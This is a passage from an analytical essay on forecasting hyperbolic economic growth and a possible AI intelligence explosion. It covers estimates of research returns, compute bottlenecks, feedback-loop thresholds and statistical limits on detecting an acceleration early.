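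That reading might be correct, since real growth has to slow before it becomes infinite. But it treats a falling growth rate as support for the model, when a rising one would have been treated as support too. To make the claim testable, Johansen and Sornette would have had to say beforehand how early the slowdown could start and what the new regime would look like. Otherwise growth could slow until 2062 without contradicting their claim.

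In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated a hyperbolic model of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks that constantly speed growth up or slow it down, so it gives a range of probable outcomes for every date. In his main estimate, the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.55th power of output, so doubling the economy raises the growth rate by almost half. The median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047.

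Roodman then ran a rolling test, fitting the model only to the data before each observation and checking where the actual figure fell within the predicted range. If the model is right, about a tenth of the observations should fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges, a tenth in the next, and so on. Output during the industrial revolution tended to fall near the top of the predicted range, and output in recent decades was lower than the model predicted. The model treats shocks as independent, so it should not miss in the same direction several times in a row. Roodman took this as a sign that real shocks are correlated over time, which would make his model's ranges too narrow.

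This is a better test than a plot of the fitted curve, because a wrong model can fail it. It also shows how little the early record contributes. Ancient observations are centuries apart, so there are only a handful to fit the model to before the industrial revolution. Like von Foerster, Roodman already knew about the acceleration when he chose his equation. He presented 2047 as evidence that long-run growth is unstable and could change drastically again, not as a prediction that output would become infinite.

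Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, raised two objections to the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The first is that the ancient data are poor. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, and the published figures are often informed guesses that later writers copied from one another. Even for the Roman era, the figures vary widely. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for the year 0, while common modern estimates range from about 170 to 300 million. If historians assumed smooth acceleration when they made their guesses, a curve fitted to those figures will reproduce that assumption.

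Garfinkel's second objection is that the record may contain separate growth regimes instead of one accelerating process. Farming and industry each raised growth for different reasons, and a smooth curve through a few such steps can look hyperbolic. Apart from the industrial revolution, he found little reliable evidence that growth rates rise in proportion to the size of the population or economy. Yakovenko's refit suggests a similar conclusion.

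Defenders of the hyperbola have several answers. Kremer's comparison of isolated landmasses doesn't depend on ancient population counts. Roodman's model produces sudden bursts of growth by chance, so distinct revolutions don't refute it. And both the hyperbola and Hanson's account allow for a future explosion, because in Hanson's account the economy has already accelerated abruptly twice.

Garfinkel's objections are stronger as criticism of the evidence than as support for a rival model. Poor data also make it hard to confirm the separate regimes, and hyperbolic growth with random variation can produce nearly the same history as a short sequence of steps. The objections do undermine any claim that thousands of years of data have tested the hyperbola. Most of the usable information comes from the period since about 1700, and population has departed from the curve for the last fifty years.

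### The record of recent AI forecasts

AI forecasts have much shorter records, but forecasters wrote many of them down before the outcomes were known. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first predictions of its own AI 2027 scenario. It found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

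One of the misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real faults in software. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75 percent. The group deserves credit for making predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. However, it also decided how to score them, and an outsider might have graded the qualitative ones differently because they leave more room for judgment.

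Applying the 65 percent to the rest of the scenario assumes that everything in it happens in the same order, only later. AI 2027 has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that would take 35 months and come in March 2028. But the simulation behind the scenario often assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last. If progress was slow because that assumption is wrong, the explosion might not come at all.

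We can't use the 2025 grade to distinguish these cases, because the scenario had barely begun to depend on feedback. Its fictional leading company doesn't get a 50 percent speedup in algorithmic progress from AI until early 2026. The 2025 predictions were mostly about how fast AI would improve before then, so forecasters who rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion could have made the same ones. Neither the predictions' mediocre grade nor a perfect one would confirm or refute the feedback.

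Expert forecasters have usually made the opposite error, predicting less AI progress than occurred. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts for several AI benchmarks. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters had expected the best system to score about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent.

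The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, found the same pattern over three years. In 2022 it ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. It graded the answers to the short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Four of these questions were about AI. Three asked for AI scores on the MATH benchmark, a broad multiple-choice exam and a test of reading long texts, and the fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

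AI did better than most participants expected on all four. Superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and AI specialists had given them 24.6 percent. The median superforecaster expected Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Anyone who relies on similar experts to forecast benchmark scores should probably adjust the forecast upwards. But four questions about related abilities are much weaker evidence than four independent tests, because underestimating the general pace of progress would make all four forecasts too low. Experts also overestimate some technologies. The same tournament's participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, and Good was too optimistic about the chance of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

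Experts' errors are also harder to diagnose than a growth model's, because the participants gave probabilities without committing to an equation, so nobody can tell which assumption failed. They may have expected progress to slow down when it continued at the same rate. In that case a plain exponential would have forecast better than they did, much as von Foerster's hyperbola did better than demographers who expected too little growth, and their surprise would not be evidence that progress was accelerating. The institute also found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected from AI. Accuracy on the benchmark questions is therefore not a reason to give more weight to a participant's view on whether an explosion would follow.

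## Estimating whether AI research feeds back strongly enough

Most AI data come from years when people did nearly all the research, so a forecast could pass every test on those data and still be wrong about research done by AI. Forecasters could estimate the factors behind past growth instead of extending the growth curve, and then work out what would change if AI did the research. Those factors include the number of researchers and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

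### Extending a trend or modelling its causes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls asking Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. The chart ran past the date when a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, to the date when it would be a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked why chips would keep improving at the same pace once such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that the trend would continue because of those minds. Yudkowsky thinks the pace depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should make chips improve faster.

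He draws on the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. It argues that a past relation may not hold after a change in whatever produced it. For example, economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, known as the Phillips curve, while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the curve shifted. To predict the effect of such a change, economists have to model the things it doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

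Moore's law reflects the work of human engineers, so it may not hold once machines do the engineering. Yudkowsky gives the extreme case of minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that they would still take eighteen months to design the next generation of chips.

The opposing approach is the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring its details. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the steps. Planners who know a project's details also tend to be more optimistic and less accurate than outsiders who have seen similar projects. Robin Hanson, the main advocate of the outside view in this debate, argues that new theories should first succeed where data are plentiful.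 Transistors on a chip are easy to count, but a causal model adds quantities that nobody has measured, such as how difficult the next chip is to design, and its author can adjust them to get the desired answer.

Yudkowsky replies that the outside view works well for predicting this year's shopping because this year's shopping closely resembles last year's. But people can't agree on which cases are similar to an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the transitions to farming and industry, and another writer chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

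He also describes a case in which knowing the causes led to a better forecast. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi predicted that after the next pull it would keep climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Someone who had only the earlier counts would have expected it to level off again. Fermi expected otherwise because he knew that the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced was about to pass 1.

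The returns parameter r has a similar role in the standard model of AI research, but nobody has measured it nearly as well.

### Estimating r from past growth

In the standard equation, the proportional growth rate of software quality is c·A^(−β)·E^λ. Suppose quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, g_A and g_E. The growing difficulty of finding ideas must then have exactly offset the growing effort, so β·g_A = λ·g_E, and

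r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares research effort with progress in several industries. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. Research effort had grown about 18-fold over the same period, or roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of about a third.

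A high r leads to hyperbolic growth only if the product of the research also supplies the research effort. Chips had an r of 5 but did not set off an explosion, because they didn't do the research.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied the approach to software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They compared several methods, from the simple ratio to Bayesian inference, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. For the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good public records, they estimated r at about 0.8. At that value, progress would still slow down even if Stockfish could write its own improvements.

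Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) found more support for an intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared the rate of software progress in several areas of AI and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. A rough calculation from that interval puts the probability that r is above 1 at about 75 to 85 percent, depending on the shape of the distribution. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong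 or that the data measure the wrong thing.

A calculation with more recent figures shows that those possibilities matter a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of how fast the inputs and outputs of AI research have grown. Staff numbers at leading developers have risen two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table assumes that staff grew 2.5-fold a year. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so the last column measures effort as a weighted average of one third staff and two thirds compute, which grows threefold a year.

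| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, at frontier scale | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.5 | 2.1 |

All four efficiency figures come from published research, yet r ranges from 0.8 to 2.5. Staff growth adds further uncertainty. If staff had doubled each year, the r of 1.2 in the second row would be 1.6, and if staff had tripled, it would be 1.0.

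### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. His evidence includes drug and agricultural research, according to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 percent. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

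One reader of the summary replied that progress can speed up even though every doubling is harder than the last, provided that research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The standard model already makes this comparison through r. With the r of 1.39 from the worked example, holding the growth rate constant after ten doublings of software quality takes about 150 times the original effort, because ideas have become harder to find. Under full automation, the research workforce grows with software quality, so the ten doublings would supply 1,024 times the original effort, and growth would speed up. If r were 0.9, holding the growth rate constant would take about 2,200 times the original effort, which is more than automation would supply, so growth would slow.

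Thorstad's examples are therefore evidence that r is low in drug research and farming. In chip research, ideas also became much harder to find, yet r was about 5. The dispute over diminishing returns depends on which of these fields AI research resembles, and direct estimates for AI are better evidence of that than examples from drug research or farming.

Thorstad has other arguments that a high past r does not refute. He expects search algorithms and other components to run out of room for improvement, and one component that AI can't speed up could hold back the rest. He also argues that ability rises much more slowly than underlying quantities such as transistor counts, which rose 33-million-fold in fifty years. He finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The same reader replied that the economic argument doesn't need a measure of intelligence, only cheaper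 research work from AI. That reply is fair as long as more or cheaper researchers of the present kind are enough, but it fails if further progress needs better researchers and they become much more expensive to produce.

### Why λ came out at 1.40

Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is well above 1, the limit that Jones's reasons for including λ would imply.

Part of the explanation is that λ is hard to estimate on its own. When effort and quality both grow steadily, only the ratio of λ to β affects the fit. A λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 would fit as well as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01. To estimate the two separately, researchers need periods in which effort grew unusually fast or slowly, and a young field has few of those. The individual estimates can therefore be far off even if the ratio is about right.

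Leaving out an input could also inflate the estimate of λ. Suppose that 1 percent more labour speeds up progress by 0.6 percent, that 1 percent more compute speeds it up by 0.4 percent, and that compute has grown twice as fast as labour. A researcher who counts only people will attribute the effect of the extra compute to them and estimate λ at 0.6 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.4. With a β of 1.01, r would seem to be 1.39, but the returns to labour alone would be only 0.59. If AI later increased the amount of research labour on a fixed stock of chips, growth would slow instead of exploding. These numbers are invented, but compute and labour did rise together, so this explanation is hard to rule out with historical data.

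Larger research communities could also have advantages, such as specialisation and shared tools. Those advantages would have to outweigh duplication by a wide margin to produce a λ of 1.40.

### Other weaknesses of the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Researchers often measure effort by counting papers in a field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies misses the work of universities and competitors. The estimate of r is too high if uncounted effort grew faster than counted effort, and too low if it grew more slowly.

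Software quality is even harder to measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the same research that gives a 2.5-fold yearly gain at frontier scale gives only 1.5-fold a year on small training runs, so some of the frontier gain may depend on growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, software progress might slow even with the same number of researchers.

Finally, all the data behind these estimates come from research done by humans. The Lucas critique applies to r as much as to Moore's law, since r describes a research process that automation would change. A thousand copies of one AI system might think of the same ideas and duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would, which would lower λ. They might also share results instantly and avoid much of the effort of coordinating people, which would raise λ. Historical data contain neither effect. Causal modelling therefore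 still requires some extrapolation, although it shows more clearly which quantities are being extrapolated.

More activity data won't show whether the feedback is strong enough either. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but they point out that such figures are not estimates of effective research effort or r. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of compute or AI assistance and compare what they discover. This would remove the link between labour and compute that makes the historical record so hard to interpret.

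### Replacing compute with labour

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a software explosion would by definition happen without more chips. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, research effort E depends on labour L and research compute K as follows:

E = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and adding labour can raise effort without limit even if compute is fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements. As L grows, the L term in the bracket shrinks to zero, and effort approaches 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting value, assuming K and L both start at 1.

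| ρ | σ | Largest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| far below −1 | near 0 | almost none |

The table assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to effort. The second row agrees with the figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A compute bottleneck of this strength would rule out a singularity from software alone but still allow a tenfold acceleration. A bottleneck with a σ of 0.5 would not allow a tenfold acceleration.

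In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI developers, using changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. The two inputs are good substitutes if developers use much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, but if the mix hardly changes, developers need both.

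In Whitfill and Wu's baseline version, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In their alternative version, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about zero. The same history can support both results because the two versions treat research compute differently. If a developer gets ten times as many chips while the experiments it needs also become ten times as large, its research compute rises tenfold in the baseline version, but in the alternative version it can run no more useful experiments than before. The alternative version therefore implies that a large number of AI researchers working with today's chips would mostly wait for experiments to finish.

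Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, so the estimate can't show which version is right. That depends on how much developers can learn from small experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test, which supports the alternative version. Cunningham and colleagues also report an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

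But heavy spending on experiments does not prove that researchers couldn't manage with less. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these extrapolations. Forethought adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This helps a lot if the experiments can stay the same size, but less if every improvement has to be tested on the most powerful models, because developers would tend to use the freed compute to make those models larger.

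History also provides an argument against a very low σ. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit on progress. This is good evidence against the formula with total compute and a strongly negative ρ, but weaker evidence against a bottleneck in frontier-scale experiments, whose number may have changed much less.

### Several feedback loops together

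Software research could also benefit from progress in other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between sectors, combined with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

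A network can explode even if none of its parts would alone, as in this example with software and hardware. Suppose that doubling software quality multiplies the speed of software progress by 2^0.8 and of hardware progress by 2^0.5, while doubling hardware quality multiplies them by 2^0.3 and 2^0.5. If hardware stands still, software progress less than doubles each time software quality doubles, so its percentage growth rate falls. Hardware's growth rate also falls if software stands still.

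If software and hardware both double, however, software progress becomes 2^1.1, or 2.14, times as fast. Because this is more than double, the growth rate of software rises. The growth rate of hardware is constant at first, then rises too as software grows faster than hardware. In general, growth accelerates in this way if the largest eigenvalue of the table of exponents exceeds 1. The table here has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.07.

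Davidson and colleagues then calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of the work automated in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The simulation shows how little automation outside software might be enough, but it assumes that AI already does all software research, so its "six years" is not a forecast from today. That figure also depends on an extrapolated pace of progress and on how quickly better software and more output lead to better hardware. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

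### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already speed up by itself if human labour and compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. In their model, the acceleration requires that

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

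Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Because the model multiplies the three, one low value can stop the acceleration even if r is well above 1. AI may write most of a company's code and still add little to research effort if the company is waiting for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues did a rough calibration, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that the condition holds if one more point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that can write and run code by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

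At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a gain of 15 percent would make it about seven times as productive. Even 3.3 times is a large increase, so the engineers may be overstating the effect in their reports, or faster coding may not speed up the rest of research as much. If either is true, the loop is further below the threshold than it seems. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

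Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either, because AI may be better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.82-fold, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises overall efficiency only 1.98-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider a loop that makes AI much better at optimising algorithms but not comparably better at most economically valuable work.

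Davidson and colleagues' simulated singularity is consistent with this calibration, and the two papers share an author, Basil Halperin. The simulation starts from full automation of software research and lets rising output pay for more research and equipment. The calibration covers the present, when people still do much of the work, and leaves out the economic feedback loops because they act more slowly. Someone who accepts both results could expect no self-sustaining acceleration now and a singularity in the model a few years after full automation. They would still have to decide how much further the gains from AI can rise before compute or hard-to-automate tasks limit them.

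In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the feedback loop needs. More capable AI can take over additional research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion requires each to improve fast enough, however fast the other improves. Recent data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is borderline.

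Tadepalli ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain quantities, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one would occur, more than all the other parameters combined. Changing this rate also moved r from 0.8 to 2.1 in the calculation with staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful new data on the rate would be how much compute developers have used to train their models since 2024.

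## Calculating how early an explosion could be detected

If AI research fed back strongly enough for an explosion, people would want to know while they could still respond. If progress followed the smooth curves of the standard equation, an ideal observer could tell accelerating growth from exponential growth almost immediately. But real progress comes in irregular steps, so a genuine acceleration is easy to confuse with a lucky streak. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell the two apart.

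### Improvements that arrive one at a time

In their model, each improvement multiplies software quality A by 1 + h. If h is 0.01, every improvement adds 1 percent, and if h is 1, every improvement doubles A. The wait for the next one is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter. The average arrival rate is proportional to A^ε, where ε = λ − β as in the standard equation, so improvements tend to come faster as A rises. Each one raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

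ℓ = ε · log(1 + h)

In the worked example, ε is 0.39, so a 1 percent improvement raises the arrival rate by 0.39 percent and a doubling raises it by 31 percent.

Randomness turns the singularity date into a range of dates. Li and colleagues keep the initial growth rate of the worked example, in which the smooth curve reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If each improvement is 1 percent, 90 percent of explosions come between months 15.5 and 17.9, because hundreds of short waits average out. If each improvement is a doubling, the 90 percent range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and 14 percent of explosions come within the first year. A single long wait for the first doubling is enough to slow the whole process.

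### A test between steady and accelerating arrivals

The observer records the first n waiting times and then decides whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which gives exponential growth, or at a rate that rises by a factor of e^ℓ with every improvement. Li and colleagues ask how large n must be to keep the chance of a wrong answer at 5 percent or less, whichever hypothesis is true.

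One waiting time is weak evidence, because random waits of this kind typically differ from their average by about as much as the average itself. After k improvements, the accelerating process has a log arrival rate kℓ above the baseline, so its next wait is shorter on average by a fraction of about kℓ. The evidence in that wait is proportional to the square of the difference, (kℓ)². Adding this up over n waits gives roughly ℓ²n³/3. A fixed error rate requires a fixed total, so n³ has to grow in proportion to 1/ℓ². For small ℓ and a 5 percent error rate, the result is

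n ≈ 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3)

The observer can therefore decide earlier when improvements are smaller. If ℓ is a thousand times smaller, the observer needs only a hundred times as many improvements. At the same overall pace of progress, improvements arrive about a thousand times as often, so the observer sees enough of them in about a tenth of the time.

The table gives the exact results of Li and colleagues for four sizes of improvement. The last column follows from their parameters.

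| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average month of decision | Average months left (90% range) | Speed of progress by then (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4 to 10.8) | 1.7 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4 to 6.9) | 3.0 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) | 11 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 89 |

With 1 percent improvements, the observer reaches a decision while progress is still less than twice as fast as at the start, and has ten months left. With doublings, the observer has seven weeks left. Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, because h doesn't correspond directly to anything observed. Developers make many small efficiency gains and occasional large advances, such as reasoning training. If the large advances account for most of the progress, there would be little warning.

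### How favourable the assumptions are

Li and colleagues call their figures illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. They deliberately made the observer's task easy by assuming that the observer knows the original arrival rate exactly. They suspect that the test would need about 1.59 times as many improvements if the rate were unknown, though they have not proved this. For 1 percent improvements, that would be about 206. The observer would then decide after a little over nine months, with about seven and a half months left.

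The observer also knows ℓ, the exact strength of the acceleration. If ℓ were unknown, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to show up in the sample. A tester can avoid this problem by specifying the weakest acceleration the test has to detect.

The calculation also assumes that the observer never misses or miscounts an improvement, which is unrealistic. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an internal model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, three of the manuscripts had been removed because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas would have to choose between 722, 719 and 372, and then decide how many had been useful to anyone.

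Finally, the calculation assumes that the observer makes a single decision and that any acceleration begins at a known time. A real monitor would check repeatedly without knowing when an acceleration might start. If each check had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 monthly checks would be 71 percent. Checks that reuse most of the same data aren't independent, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. Li and colleagues leave repeated checks and an unknown start as open problems.

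This limit applies only to observers who rely on arrival times. Someone inside an AI company who knew how much of the research AI was doing and how much the company was spending could detect an explosion earlier.

### Forecasting the date from inside an explosion

Knowing that an explosion is under way doesn't make it much easier to predict when the singularity will arrive. Suppose that all the parameters are known and every improvement is a doubling. The average time left is then 4.22 times the expected wait for the next doubling, with a 90% range of 2.15 to 7.10 times. These multiples stay the same however far the explosion has gone, because after each doubling the process is a faster copy of what it was before. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only in proportion to the time left. The 90% range is about 2 to 7 months when the expected wait is one month, and about 2 to 7 weeks when it is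 one week.

Li and colleagues conclude that if a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready in time with 95 percent probability, preparation must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to begin preparing.

Uncertainty about r can make the average wait for the singularity infinite, even if r is certain to be above 1 and an explosion is certain to happen. The smooth curve's singularity date, 1/(εg), is far in the future when r is barely above 1 and ε is close to zero. At the worked example's growth rate, the wait is about 17 months if ε is 0.39, 14 years if it is 0.039 and 139 years if it is 0.0039. If values near zero are about equally likely, ε is a tenth as likely to be below 0.0039 as below 0.039, but the waits are ten times as long. Each further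 tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average wait, and there are infinitely many steps.

To illustrate this, Li and colleagues chose a distribution for r that matches the 90% interval cited by Chan and colleagues. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the chance of waiting more than five years is 15%, and the chance of waiting more than ten is 7%. The infinite average is a good reason for forecasters to publish a median, or the probability of an explosion by a given date, instead of an average date. It is not a realistic prediction, since r would hardly stay constant for centuries.

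### Whether setbacks can prevent an explosion

In this model, bad luck can delay an explosion but can't prevent one when r is above 1, because A never falls. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, allowed setbacks as well:

dA = kA² dt + σA² dW

The first term gives the simplest hyperbola. The second adds random shocks of typical size σA², which are as likely to lower A as to raise it. Kendiukhov simulated the equation with k and σ both at 0.05. Without shocks, growth at that k would explode after 25 periods. Some runs exploded around period 26, others around period 85 or 180, and some had not exploded by period 200. When the shocks were large compared with k, growth did not take off within a reasonable time.

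The equation is even less explosive than the simulations suggest. The standard rules for random processes show that the shocks push 1/A away from zero, and push harder the closer it gets. A therefore never becomes infinite, however small σ is. It ends up fluctuating at levels of the order of k/σ², which is about 20 when k and σ are both 0.05. The simulated explosions must have been temporary spikes or errors from calculating in discrete time steps.

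This result depends on shocks that destroy existing progress and grow with the square of A. A failed training run or a chip shortage may slow AI research, but developers don't forget the methods they already have. Random delays between lasting improvements seem more realistic, so Kendiukhov's equation is weak evidence that bad luck could stop an explosion.

Kendiukhov also found that noise can make hyperbolic growth look exponential. His claim that exponential growth can't be mistaken for hyperbolic growth is too strong, because a run of unusually quick improvements in a short record can look like an acceleration. The arrival test limits false alarms to 5 percent for that reason.

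### The limits of a finite record

All these calculations assume a functional form. Ord points out that without a strong assumption like this, no finite record can confirm or rule out a singularity. The blow-up integral runs over every level of A up to infinity, but the observed gains cover only a finite part of that range.

Suppose A has doubled ten times, and each doubling took 24 percent less time than the one before. The doubling time could now stay constant, which would give exponential growth, or it could keep shrinking at the same rate, which would give a singularity. The record is consistent with both. Years of slowing growth would not rule out a singularity either, since growth might speed up later.

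Ord still counts measured returns as evidence. An explosion is more likely if a 1 percent rise in A increases the speed of progress by more than 1 percent, and less likely if the increase is smaller. He would also look at how those returns are changing and how short the generation time can become. But near the border between the two outcomes, tiny differences in returns lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect those differences.

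### Detecting a large but finite acceleration

A forecaster who only wants to know whether AI progress will become ten times faster does not need to determine whether a singularity will occur. A finite record can show whether the tenfold speedup has happened.

The warning before a tenfold acceleration is shorter, however, because that acceleration comes before the singularity. In the model with 1 percent improvements, the observer would conclude that growth was accelerating about 8.4 months before progress became ten times faster. With 10 percent improvements, the warning would come about 3.9 months before. With doublings there would be no warning, because the ninth doubling both completes the sample and takes progress past ten times its original speed.

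Sudden changes are easier to detect once they have happened. If the arrival rate jumped tenfold, three waiting times after the jump would be enough to distinguish the new rate from the old one with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If the rate only doubled, the observer would need 23 waiting times. At the worked example's initial growth rate, 23 improvements at the doubled arrival rate take about three weeks if each raises A by 1 percent, and more than four years if each doubles A. These figures, too, assume that the observer knows the old rate and when the change occurred.

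### Seeing a plateau coming

An observer may also want to know whether fast growth is about to level off. A logistic curve grows at the rate g(1 − A/K), so its growth rate has fallen by only 1 percent when A reaches 1 percent of the ceiling K. If A started far below the ceiling, it is also below the original exponential by the same percentage. The table assumes that A initially doubled every four months.

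| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall in growth rate and level | Months until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27 |
| 10% | 10% | 13 |
| 25% | 25% | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

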